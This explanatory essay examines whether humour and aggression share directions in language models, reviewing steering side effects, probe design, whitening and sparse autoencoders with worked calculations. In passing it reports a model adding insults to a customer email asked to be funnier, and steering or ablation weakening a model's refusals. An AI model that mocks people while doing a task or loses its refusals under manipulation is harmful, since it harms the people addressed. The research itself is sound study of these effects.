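Chang and colleagues tested four qualities other than humour and aggression, all of which a program can calculate without a judge: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They took 64 texts from news, novels, Reddit and television synopses, and made 32 requests for each, such as making it longer and more formal with less diverse language. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but the lowest median orthogonality, from Llama 3.3 70B, was still 0.718. At that value, a text moves at about 46 degrees to the line of change the user asked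 for.

This doesn't mean that 72% of the change was unwanted, because orthogonality also rises when a model neglects a quality that the user named, and each request named three of the four. If a user asks for increases of 0.4 in both length and formality, and the model makes the text 0.4 longer but no more formal, orthogonality is 0.71 even though the model changed nothing that the user wanted left alone.

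Clearer evidence of side effects comes from requests to change reading difficulty that didn't mention formality. When Llama 3.3 70B made texts harder to read, it tended to make them more formal too. It was also better at requests that moved the two qualities in the same direction (steering error 0.404) than at requests that moved them in opposite directions, such as "harder to read and less formal" (0.535). The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the experiment showed the same pattern. A request for funnier and less aggressive text might be difficult for the same reason.

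Telling the model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem, even when the prompt gave this priority over sounding natural. Having the model write several versions and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four versions, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for single rewrites by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Llama could therefore separate the qualities better than it usually did. Gains came slowly beyond four versions, and a user would need a reliable way to score them.

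The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce its steering error, using only reading difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. The gap in orthogonality between same-direction and opposite-direction requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mainly because the same-direction requests got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. The opposite-direction requests hardly improved, going from 0.330 to 0.317. The researchers nevertheless report, based on the smaller gap, that training disentangled the two qualities. The comparison with the untrained model is also awkward because that model had returned 13% of texts unchanged in a related test, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

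### Length, trade-offs and confused judges

Several of these results could arise in a model whose directions don't overlap at all, most obviously because the replies differ in length. In CASSE, replies prompted with "concise" or "efficient" were longer than the neutral reply in fewer than 21% of comparisons, while "engaging" replies were longer in 74.6%. Longer replies also tended to seem friendlier and more empathetic. A two-sentence answer about how a quantum computer works leaves little room to show expertise, so concise replies might be judged less expert even if the model represented concision and expertise separately.

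Length can't explain everything in the matrix. Replies with the instruction to be impartial were somewhat shorter than neutral ones and still seemed more impartial. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of length during fine-tuning by comparing three kinds of training: on short answers in a new style, on long answers in the original style, and on equally short answers without the new style. The result was inconclusive. The side effect of the third kind fell between those of the other two, so neither length nor style alone accounted for it, and the estimate was rough because there were only three runs of each.

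The funny version of the desk email has 52 words between the greeting and the sign-off, compared with 39 in the draft, and most of the extra words are in the insults. A fair comparison would use a plain rewrite of about 52 words. Even so, length would explain only why there was room for new material, not why the model added insults.

Some qualities also conflict in the writing itself. A brief answer has to leave out some of the details and qualifications that make an expert sound like one. Chang and colleagues give an example in which the conflict is measurable. Their measure of reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school year a reader needs to have reached:

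grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Formal English tends to use longer words, which raise the reading grade. When asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B used phrases like "the individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". The average word grew from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables while the sentences stayed about as long, so the text became roughly seven grades harder. The trained model avoided this trade-off by shortening its sentences. Its words also grew longer, to an average of 1.4 syllables, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, and the grade fell slightly. Humour and politeness should conflict less than formality and readability do, since many jokes have no victim.

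Chang and colleagues also tested whether the link between qualities came from the source texts. They used a regression to remove the influence of the source text and the instruction, then looked at how the remaining changes in Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites were correlated. Many correlations that were positive in the source texts were negative among these changes, which suggests that the model wasn't simply preserving the source texts' patterns. The link may still come from correlations in the model's training text, which the regression didn't include.

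The third alternative is that the judge confuses one quality with another. Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare source texts with rewrites, and checked its answers against their formulas. It agreed with them 84% of the time on length, 73% on formality and on reading difficulty, and 67% on variety of vocabulary, where guessing would give 50%. Not every disagreement was an error by the judge. It was asked which text was more verbose, which isn't quite the same as longer, and the formulas can give strange results. One news story's reading difficulty score rose by a whole grade band, from 9.9 to 12.6, after the trained model added slang such as "totally getting roasted", because the filler words lengthened its sentences.

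CASSE used a judge of about the same size, and the judge's prompt didn't define "expert" or "polite". Such a judge may show a halo effect, in which a reply that seems better overall wins on every quality. When Qwen3's prompt named efficiency as well as politeness, its win rate for politeness rose from 0.697 to 0.983. Cho and colleagues suggest that a polite reply seems more polite when it is also efficient, but the judge may simply have preferred the better reply. Researchers could check this by giving the judge pairs of replies that people had written to differ only in efficiency. If the more efficient reply also won most of the comparisons on politeness, at least part of the side effect would come from the judge.

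## Measuring overlap in a model's activations

A researcher with access to a model's activations can estimate its directions for humour and aggression and measure the angle between them, instead of judging finished texts. Choosing the example texts used to estimate the directions is harder than the calculation, which is easy, because a poor choice can make perpendicular directions appear to overlap.

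### From example texts to a cosine

Researchers usually estimate a concept's direction with a difference-of-means vector. For humour, this is the average activation on funty texts minus the average on plain ones at the same layer. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, so if both consist of complaints about furniture, the part of the activations due to furniture should cancel and the part due to humour should remain. Aggressive and non-aggressive texts give a second vector in the same way, and the cosine between the two vectors is the estimated overlap.

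Researchers differ in which activations they average. Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour, each with one prompt expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and took the activation at the last token of each prompt. Others average over a whole reply. Activations at the end of a prompt reflect what the model is about to write, while those over a reply reflect text already written, so the two methods may give humour vectors with different cosine similarities to the aggression vector.

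Any cosine needs a comparison. The 0.016 typical of random directions is too low a bar if the activations vary mainly within a smaller space. Shuffling the labels gives a fairer one. The researcher pools the funny and plain texts, splits them at random into two groups and computes a vector from the groups, then does the same with the aggressive and non-aggressive texts. A thousand repetitions show which cosines chance produces in this model with these texts. In theory, their standard deviation is about 1/√*D*, where

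*D* = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their entries vary together, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *D* is the effective number of dimensions. For example, *D* is 100 if the activations vary equally in 100 dimensions and not at all in the rest.

Using the same plain texts for both vectors can make them look related even if neither humour nor aggression leaves any trace in the activations. In that case, the averages for the funny, aggressive and plain texts would differ only by noise, and with sets of equal size they would be about equally far apart. The three averages would form a roughly equilateral triangle, so the vectors from the plain average to the other two would have a cosine of about cos 60°, or 0.5. Using separate plain texts for each vector removes this effect.

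Noise can also make an overlap look smaller than it is. If humour vectors from two separate sets of examples have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of about √0.5, or 0.71, with the direction they share. A true cosine of 0.28 between humour and aggression would then be measured as about 0.2, even if the aggression vector had no noise.

Braun describes a check for paired examples that averages the cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the overall vector. A low average means that the differences point in different directions. If half the pairs differed by a pun and half by ridicule, and these had perpendicular directions of equal length, every pair would have a cosine of 0.71 with the overall vector, and that vector would represent neither kind of humour well.

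### When the funny examples are also aggressive

The most serious error comes from the examples themselves. Suppose that the true directions for humour and aggression are perpendicular vectors of length 1, *h* and *a* (in this calculation *h* is a direction, not an activation). Every funny text moves the activation by *h* and every aggressive text moves it by *a*, from a starting point *b*. If 40% of the funny examples and 10% of the plain ones are aggressive, the averages are

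funny: *b* + *h* + 0.4*a*

plain: *b* + 0.1*a*

and the estimated humour vector is *h* + 0.3*a*. Its cosine with *a* is 0.3 / √(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.29, although the true cosine is zero.

The usual checks don't detect this. A cosine of 0.29 is 18 standard deviations from zero, judged against the cosines between random directions. More examples would only make the estimate more precise. Shuffling the labels doesn't help either, because the two sets differ in aggression and shuffling removes that difference from the comparison.

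Balancing the examples does help. If 25% of both sets are aggressive, the difference is (*b* + *h* + 0.25*a*) − (*b* + 0.25*a*) = *h*, and the cosine with *a* is zero. Any share works if it is the same in both sets, but the insults must also be equally harsh. If the insults in the funny texts moved the activation twice as far, the difference would be *h* + 0.25*a*.

The aggression vector can have the same fault. If jokes are 30 percentage points more common among the aggressive examples than among the others, the estimate is *a* + 0.3*h*. Its cosine similarity with *h* + 0.3*a* is 0.6 / 1.09, or about 0.55, so two modest imbalances can make unrelated concepts look closely related.

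This kind of contamination is realistic. In the jokes generated for *Engagement Undermines Safety*, humour scores generally rose with toxicity. A researcher who used the highest-scoring jokes as funny examples and the lowest-scoring as unfunny ones would probably get a humour vector that pointed partly towards toxicity, even if the model's own directions for humour and toxicity were perpendicular.

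Another difficulty arises when the model writes the examples itself. Many researchers ask a model for humorous and serious replies and compute the humour vector from its own activations. If the model tends to mock people when it jokes, for whatever reason, the humorous replies will contain more mockery. That mockery would then produce the measured overlap rather than result from it.

A safer design uses four versions of each text. In this invented example, all four have 16 words, so length can't account for a difference between them.

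| | Kind | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The desk came with three legs. Please send the fourth as soon as you possibly can. | The desk came with three legs. Send the fourth this week, you lazy and stupid man. |
| Funny | The desk came with three legs. Please send the fourth before my soup reaches the keyboard. | The desk came with three legs. Please find someone who can count and send the fourth. |

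The humour vector is the average activation for the funny row minus the average for the plain row, and the aggression vector is the average for the right column minus the average for the left column. With a few hundred such sets, anyone could run the test on an open model.

Balancing works perfectly only if the effects of humour and aggression are additive. A model might also represent mockery with an extra vector *m*, so that texts in the bottom right corner move by *h* + *a* + *m*. The balanced vectors are then *h* + *m*/2 and *a* + *m*/2. If *m* also has length 1 and is perpendicular to *h* and *a*, the cosine between the balanced vectors is 0.2. Computing the humour vector separately for each column would reveal this, because the two results would differ by *m*. For the customer with the broken desk, the left column's result is more useful because it shows whether the model has a direction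 for kind jokes that avoids aggression.

### Personality traits that overlap

A brief search found no published cosine between a humour direction and an aggression direction in a language model, though it could have missed one. Separate studies cover humour and hostility. Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours, which include adding humour but not hostility. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) describes a hostility vector, but it concerns conflict between groups, not comedy. The closest published comparisons are between personality traits and between emotions.

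Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, built vectors for ten traits, the opposite ends of the five dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. For each trait, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote five pairs of instructions that encouraged or suppressed it, along with 40 questions. The model under study answered half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the difference between its average activations gave the trait vector. Some of the cosines were large:

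| Traits | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract, which calls the vectors "approximately orthogonal". The outgoing and careless vectors, for example, are about 51 degrees apart. Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that sociable people neglect details. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that networks can store words that occur together along nearby directions, but Feng and colleagues didn't compare the cosines with any training text.

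The examples could also have produced the overlap. *PERSONA* begins its definition of "careless" with "spontaneous, flexible" and includes comfort with improvisation, while it defines "outgoing" as energetic, talkative and assertive. Many people would call an energetic, talkative person spontaneous. If instructions based on these definitions led to spontaneous answers for both traits, the vectors would overlap even if the model had learned no stereotype about outgoing people.

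A third possibility is that several vectors partly reflect a general departure from the model's normal behaviour. Without steering, the model scored 96.1 out of 100 for calm and 93.5 for dependability, but only 13.0 for nervousness and 2.8 for carelessness. Instructions to be nervous or careless, or to suppress calm or dependability, push it away from its usual behaviour. If these departures share a direction, the nervous and careless vectors should point towards it, and the calm and dependable vectors away from it. The signs for those traits in the table fit this account. It explains less about "outgoing", for which the model scored 45.4 without steering.

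The same thing could happen with humour and aggression, because a chatbot's usual manner is polite and serious, and both jokes and insults depart from it. A researcher could test this by measuring how far each vector overlaps with vectors for harmless departures, such as rhyming or talking like a pirate. If humour overlapped with pirate speech as much as with aggression, there would be little reason to think its overlap with aggression had anything to do with hostility.

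Even where the cosines in *PERSONA* were large, steering had fairly small side effects. When Feng and colleagues steered the model strongly towards nervousness, its nervousness score rose by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4.

To find out whether training text causes an overlap, researchers need to compare models trained on different text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares a small model trained on ordinary web pages with one trained on the same pages plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Toxicity probes were slightly more accurate overall in the model trained with the 4chan posts. Researchers could test the explanation directly by adding a collection of insulting jokes instead and comparing the two models' humour–aggression cosines.

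### Whitening

The cosine also depends on how much ordinary texts vary in each direction. Suppose informality, wordplay and hostility are perpendicular unit vectors. If a humour vector is 0.6 informality plus 0.8 wordplay, and an aggression vector is 0.6 informality plus 0.8 hostility, the cosine between them is 0.36, all of it from informality. If ordinary texts vary a lot in informality, it is unsurprising that the two vectors share it.

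Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that ordinary activations vary equally in every direction. For two vectors *v* and *w*, the whitened cosine is

cos(Σ^(−1/2) *v*, Σ^(−1/2) *w*)

If informality varies three times as much as the other two ingredients, whitening divides the informality part of each vector by three relative to the rest, and the cosine falls from 0.36 to 0.06. If informality varies a third as much, the cosine rises to 0.84.

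A covariance matrix estimated from a limited number of texts is unreliable in directions where the activations hardly vary, and whitening magnifies exactly those directions. Ong and colleagues therefore mixed the estimate with a matrix that assumes equal variation everywhere:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ(tr Σ / *d*) *I*

where *d* is the number of dimensions, *I* is the identity matrix and λ sets the mixture. In Gemma 3 4B, the changes that whitening made to the cosines between behaviours were, taken together, 82 to 85% as large as the original cosines. Neither version predicted the side effects of steering well.

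The ordinary cosine gives the arithmetic effect of a push along the humour vector on the aggression reading at that layer. The whitened cosine is better for finding out whether humour and aggression share something that most texts lack. Researchers who report only one should explain why they chose it, because a reader could otherwise take 0.36 as strong evidence of a link or 0.06 as evidence that there is none.

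### Anger and playfulness in Claude

The most detailed map of related concepts is in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. It wrote 1,200 stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average over all the emotions.

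Using the same topics for every emotion prevents a common problem, in which the vectors pick up differences in topic because, for example, the angry stories are about traffic and the happy ones are about weddings. The researchers also found that the vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they removed from each vector the directions that accounted for half of the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text. Their main findings were the same without this step.

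Anger, hostility and frustration fell into one of ten clusters, while joy and excitement fell into another. The main axis along which the vectors differed accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The next accounted for 15% and separated serene states from what the researchers call "angry/playful arousal". Positions on the first axis correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (0.81), and positions on the second with ratings of how intense they are (0.66).

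Anger and playfulness are similar in intensity, which could contribute to an overlap between joking and aggression. But they differ in pleasantness, which accounts for more of the variation. Suppose the playful vector scores 0.5 for pleasantness and 0.4 for intensity, and the angry one scores −0.5 and 0.4. The two axes would contribute −0.25 + 0.16 = −0.09 to the cosine, and the remaining 59% of the variation could make the cosine positive or negative. Sofroniew and colleagues charted the cosines between all the emotions, but they don't give a figure for playful and hostile in their discussion.

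"Amusing" is among the five words that the calm vector makes most likely, while the words it makes least likely include a swear word and "desperate". The five words that the angry vector makes most likely are "anger", "angry", "rage", "fury" and the same swear word. These lists also fit gentle amusement better than hostile amusement, though a list of five words is weak evidence.

These vectors also represent how characters feel rather than what they write, and a calm person can write a cruel joke. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a much simpler program applied to the same stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might find a similar structure, so the geometry may not be specific to how Claude works.

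Across the 14 layers tested, the pattern of cosines was fairly stable from the early-middle layers onwards. But what the vectors respond to changed between layers. When a user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of a painkiller, the early layers showed no clear difference in fear at the point where the doses differed, but the later layers did. An early layer might likewise react to "idiot" the same way in a joke and in an insult. A humour–aggression cosine found only in early layers may therefore reflect shared vocabulary.

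### Reading aggression before the reply begins

A probe can show when aggression first appears in the model's activations. If the aggression reading rises only after the model has written an insult, the probe may just be recognising the insult. If it rises as soon as the customer asks for a funnier email, the model represented something aggressive before it started writing.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that such early readings are informative. In their format, the model's reply follows the word "Assistant" and a colon. The emotion readings at that colon correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The readings at the colon also seem to reflect the coming reply more than the user's mood, since they correlated at 0.11 with those for the user. These figures come from just eight prompts, with 20 tokens of each reply.

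One test for humour would be to give the model Dana Reyes's draft with one of three requests: make it clearer, make it funnier, or make it funnier but be kind to Mr Harlow. A higher aggression reading at the colon for "funnier" than for "clearer" would suggest that the mockery starts with the request. The model might have interpreted the request as an invitation to ridicule, or its directions for humour and aggression might overlap. The third request helps to distinguish these explanations. If the reading falls to the level for "clearer", the model can represent a kind joke without the extra aggression. If it stays high, overlap becomes more plausible.

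The probe needs balanced examples too. If its direction is *a* + 0.3*h*, a request for humour will raise the aggression reading even when the activations contain no aggression.

The probe that best detects a concept in a model's activations may not be the right one for measuring the angle between two concepts' directions. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of finding a direction for humour and four other concepts in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with and without chat training. They used the difference of means; logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates the two sets of examples; and principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which randomly paired examples differ most, without using the labels.

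Logistic regression was generally the most accurate at recognising concepts. But if humour and aggression overlap, and some of the serious examples are aggressive, the most accurate humour probe may give no weight to anything the two concepts share, to avoid classifying insults as jokes. Its direction could then be perpendicular to aggression even though the concepts overlap. A difference-of-means vector from balanced examples would keep the shared part.

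Two vectors labelled "humour" can have quite different effects in the same model, depending on the method used to find them. Von Rütte and colleagues scored how much each vector changed the amount of humour in a model's replies, allowing for lost fluency. In the chat version of Llama 2, the difference of means scored 0.333 and logistic regression scored 0.346. In Mistral without chat training, they scored 0.309 and 0.153.

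They also compared models before and after chat training. Truthfulness, appropriateness and overall quality became easier to recognise from the activations, while humour and creativity changed little. This doesn't support the idea that human ratings reshape humour, but it is only weak evidence against that idea, because the direction for humour can turn towards aggression without humour becoming easier or harder to recognise.

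### Vectors that don't match their labels

Von Rütte and colleagues also built a vector for appropriateness, a possible opposite of aggression. They counted a reply as appropriate if it complied with a harmless request or refused a toxic one. In the later layers of Llama 2's chat version, a probe could detect appropriateness with about 90% accuracy. But steering with the vector changed whether the models complied with requests in general, harmful or not.

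Unbalanced examples don't obviously explain this failure. The researchers paired each request with both a compliant reply and a refusal, so the appropriate and inappropriate sets should have contained about the same number of compliant replies and refusals. A trustworthy cosine requires balanced examples, but balance doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the concept it is named after. If humour overlapped with this vector, the overlap would be with willingness to comply rather than politeness.

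*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports a similar problem with toxicity. The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector from toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, then removed that direction from the model's activations. The model stopped refusing outright but still didn't write toxic text, and the researchers concluded that they had not found a valid direction for toxicity. The vector seems to have captured part of refusal instead. Refusals are rarely funny, so the vector's cosine with a humour direction could easily be negative for reasons unrelated to aggression.

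Toxicity may also have several directions. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) compares the main toxic direction in each layer of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Some of these directions were similar and others were not. In two of the middle layers, the words closest to the direction were mainly swear words, while in layers near the end they were single letters and words such as "and" and "the". A friendly joke can contain swearing, and the jibes at Mr Harlow contain none, so a cosine with a swearing direction would miss the aggression that matters here.

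Researchers often use labelled internet comments as examples. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used 561,808 of them, each marked toxic or not, to train a probe on GPT-2. So many examples reduce noise, but the probe still learns whatever the labellers considered toxic.

Researchers can also measure overlap by comparing sets of neurons instead of single directions. *SEDATE* (2026) picks out the neurons that respond most selectively to aggressive text, then averages their positive activations while the model writes. To compare two languages, it uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The same index could be used to compare humour and aggression. Two random sets that each contained 1% of all neurons would have an index of about 0.005. This method needs balanced texts as much as the cosine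 does, because the funny examples could otherwise be full of insults.

### Sparse autoencoders

A cosine doesn't show what two directions have in common. Sparse autoencoders may help, because a researcher can inspect their components one at a time. For an activation *x*, a basic version computes

*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x*′ = *Dz* + *c*

Each entry of *z* is the strength of one component, and the matching column of *D*, usually scaled to length 1, is that component's direction (*D* is now a matrix rather than a number of dimensions). There are typically many more components than dimensions. Training adjusts the network to reduce

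‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σ*z*ᵢ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises the total strength of the components, so that only a few are active for any one text.

A researcher can study an overlap by finding the components that are more active on funny texts than on plain ones, then checking which are also more active on aggressive texts. Reading the passages that activate a shared component most strongly may show whether it represents exaggeration, which is harmless, or a victim. The researcher should also check whether separate components for humour and aggression merely tend to be active together, because two components can be active on many of the same texts even if their directions are perpendicular.

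The training can merge features that occur together. Suppose a mocking joke has the activation *h* + *a*, where the two directions are again perpendicular and of length 1. Two separate components, each with a strength of 1, would rebuild it at a total strength of 2, while a single component in the direction (*h* + *a*)/√2 would need a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. If mocking jokes are common enough, the penalty therefore favours giving them their own component. A researcher who mistook that component for humour in general would find a cosine of 0.71 with aggression instead of 0.

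Merging can also happen when an autoencoder has too few components. Suppose it has one component for funny texts but none for aggression, and that 40% of funny texts and 10% of other texts are aggressive. The direction that rebuilds the activations with the least squared error is then *h* + 0.3*a*, the same contaminated vector as before. Here the imbalance comes from the autoencoder's training text, so balancing the examples afterwards doesn't remove it.

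Training autoencoders of several sizes would reveal a merger caused by too few components, since a larger autoencoder could represent aggression separately. But it might still merge the two concepts if doing so lowers the penalty, because it also has more room for components that represent common combinations. The four versions of the desk email provide a simple way to distinguish a component for humour, which should be active on both funny versions, from one for mocking jokes, which should be active only on the version that tells Mr Harlow to find someone who can count.

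## What happens when the activations are changed

To find out whether pushing a model towards one concept brings another into its writing, a researcher has to change the activations and read the resulting text. Ong and colleagues have done this for thousands of pairs of behaviours, and their results suggest that geometry alone is a poor predictor of side effects. No published experiment of this kind seems to have tested humour and aggression together, although researchers have the tools to do it.

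### Steering 67 behaviours one at a time

The three models were Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B from Google and Qwen2.5 7B from Alibaba, all small and open. The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector *v* of length 1 and added it at a middle layer, at every token:

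*h*′ = *h* + α*nv*

Here *n* is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so an α of 0.05 means a push of 5% of that length.

A behaviour can only appear if the prompt creates an opportunity for it, so they used 96 prompts of six kinds, including vague requests ("Book me a flight"), broken code, story ideas and messages from upset users, such as one complaining that a "stupid app" has crashed for the third time. For each vector, they found the widest range of α, in both directions, at which the replies stayed readable. They generated four replies to each prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.

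The next step was to fit a straight line, for each prompt, to the scores on behaviour *j* as the push towards behaviour *i* grew stronger. The slope of that line is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)*s* / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where *s* is the score of a reply and ᾱ is the average strength. The average slope over the 96 prompts gives one entry of the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying by the width of the range converts it into points on the judge's scale. Suppose, for illustration, that steering from −0.04 to 0.04 along a humour vector lowers the empathy score steadily from 2.6 to 2.2. The slope is −5, the width is 0.08, and the effect is −0.4 points.

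The experiment produced about 128,000 replies and more than 8 million scores per model. Some vectors did not reliably change even the behaviour they were meant to change. Excluding these vectors left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen, but all 67 behaviours stayed in the columns.

Side effects were common. After a correction for the number of tests, 33% of the pairs in Gemma 3 4B and about half in the other two models showed a significant effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest in Gemma 3 4B was slightly over 1 point. In that model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, compared with only 9 for steering towards the detection of harmful intent. In a small check, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so random disturbance of the model doesn't explain the effects.

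The matrix is a good record of what LLM judges detect, but it is less certain that readers would notice the same things. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on the replies both scored (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated replies to check 15 of the behaviours, the ratings met the team's standard for agreement with the judge on only four.

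### One axis behind most of the side effects

About 64% of the variation in each model's matrix follows a single pattern, from terse replies to elaborate ones with examples, unrequested suggestions and background explanation. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points and the score for initiative by 0.90. Hundreds of apparently separate side effects are therefore largely the same change in how much the model writes.

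The judge's scoring tendencies don't seem to have produced this pattern. In replies without steering, the strongest pattern in the same 67 scores accounted for only 9 to 10% of the variation. The axis also remained after Ong and colleagues removed the usual effect of reply length on the judge's scores. Differences in length could account for at most 19% of the variation in the matrix.

The axis complicates any test of humour. A joke usually adds something that a plain message doesn't need, so a humour vector may well also push the model towards elaboration, with its side effects. The customer's desk email might gain an extra sentence about the warehouse that happens to be rude. Steering towards analogies, which also add material, would be a useful comparison. If aggression rose as much with analogies as with jokes, humour itself would explain little of the increase.

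Elaboration explains only part of the results. After the main axis was subtracted, 43 to 50% of the significant effects kept most of their size, and at least 80% kept their sign. A specific link between humour and aggression could exist alongside the general one.

### Effects that differ by direction

The pairs mentioned earlier, in which steering towards A raises B but steering towards B lowers A, numbered 39 in Gemma 3 4B, 95 in Gemma 3 12B and 53 in Qwen. In a stricter test of each pair, all 39 held up in Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 that could be tested held up in Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of the 53 held up in Qwen.

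Because cosine is symmetric, it gives the same prediction for both effects in a pair. If the effects are +0.3 and −0.3, the best such prediction is zero. For behaviours left out of the fitting, the ordinary cosine explained 6% of the variation in effects in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen. The 23% given earlier comes from the best of several variants, which the researchers could identify only after measuring the effects.

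Asymmetry can't be the only problem with cosine, though. Any square matrix splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, in which the two entries for a pair are equal and opposite. The antisymmetric part makes up 35 to 41% of the total squared size of the effects, according to an appendix. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore have captured more than half of the total, or somewhat less if the effects of each vector on its own behaviour are left out. Cosine does much worse than that, so it also misses most of the symmetric part. Steering towards a harmless quality can also weaken a model's refusals, and the cosine with a refusal direction was not a useful predictor of this.

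The asymmetry is less mysterious if steering towards a behaviour and recognising it involve different directions. Take an invented model with two dimensions, in which the humour vector is *v* = (1, 0) and the aggression vector is *a* = (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6. Suppose that the later layers recognise aggression along (0.6, 0.8) and humour along (1, −1), because most hostile texts aren't funny. Then

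effect of humour on aggression = (1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6

effect of aggression on humour = (0.6, 0.8) · (1, −1) = −0.2

In this model, making a text funnier makes it more aggressive, but making it more aggressive makes it less funny. Real jokes could plausibly follow the same pattern. For example, the rewritten desk email is ruder than the draft because it is funnier, while a version that simply calls Mr Harlow an idiot is ruder but not funny.

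### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues built their forecast on the same distinction. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, they trained two things. One was a probe *rⱼ* for each behaviour, which reads it from the activations four or five layers after the point where they steer. The other was a linear map *W*, which estimates what the later activation will be, given the earlier one. The forecast effect of steering towards *i* on behaviour *j* is

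*M̂ᵢⱼ* = (*Wvᵢ*) · *rⱼ*

Swapping *i* and *j* now gives a different number, because the steered behaviour is represented by a vector and the measured one by a probe. The method needs no steered text and can cover behaviours that the researchers couldn't steer.

Among the tenth of pairs with the largest forecast effects, the forecast predicted the sign correctly in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But in a similar comparison in the appendix, ordinary cosine predicted the sign correctly in 66 to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the differences between the two methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

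The forecast's advantage over cosine is clearer in ranking side effects. For a behaviour whose side effects were not used to build the forecast, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. Cosine is therefore a poor guide to the whole set of side effects, but a large cosine still gives some indication of an effect's direction. If a careful measurement found a large positive cosine between humour and aggression, it would be reasonable to expect humour steering to increase aggression.

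The size of an effect depended more on which behaviour was measured than on which was steered. The measured behaviour alone accounted for 34 to 49% of the variation in size, compared with 5 to 15% for the steered behaviour alone. Some qualities change a lot whatever the experimenter steers. If aggression is one of them, a researcher who steers only humour would miss this, so a rise in aggression under humour steering needs to be compared with its rise under many other kinds of steering.

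Most of the remaining error came from the probes. Replacing the map's estimate with the real change in activations helped only modestly, while refitting the probes to the measured effects of steering helped a lot. In Gemma 3 4B, refitting raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.65. So the direction that best detects a behaviour in ordinary text may not be the one that best tracks it during steering.

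### Humour in the cross-effect matrix

For humour, the judge scored how far a reply "weaves wit, wry observations, light puns, or comedic framing" into its content, rather than being entirely serious. In Gemma 3 4B, steering with the humour vector changed the humour score in the intended direction.

The list does not include hostility. The closest behaviours on it are empathy (acknowledging the user's feelings) and de-escalation (calming an upset user), but neither is the opposite of aggression. A reply to an angry customer that makes a pun about desks may show no empathy without attacking anyone.

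The paper gives no individual figures for humour. It lists the nine strongest effects in Gemma 3 4B, which range from 0.89 to 1.09 points in size, and none of them involves humour. Any side effect of humour steering in that model was therefore no larger than about 0.9 points, which could still be substantial. Ong and colleagues released the full matrices, so anyone can look up the effect of humour on empathy and de-escalation. Measuring the effect on hostility would require the judge to score the existing replies with one more rubric.

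### Steering compared with prompting

So far the evidence suggests that steering is no better than prompting at changing one quality without changing others. If it were better, that would suggest that models store the qualities separately and that prompts mix them up. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen of the methods change the activations, two are kinds of prompting, and two are kinds of fine-tuning.

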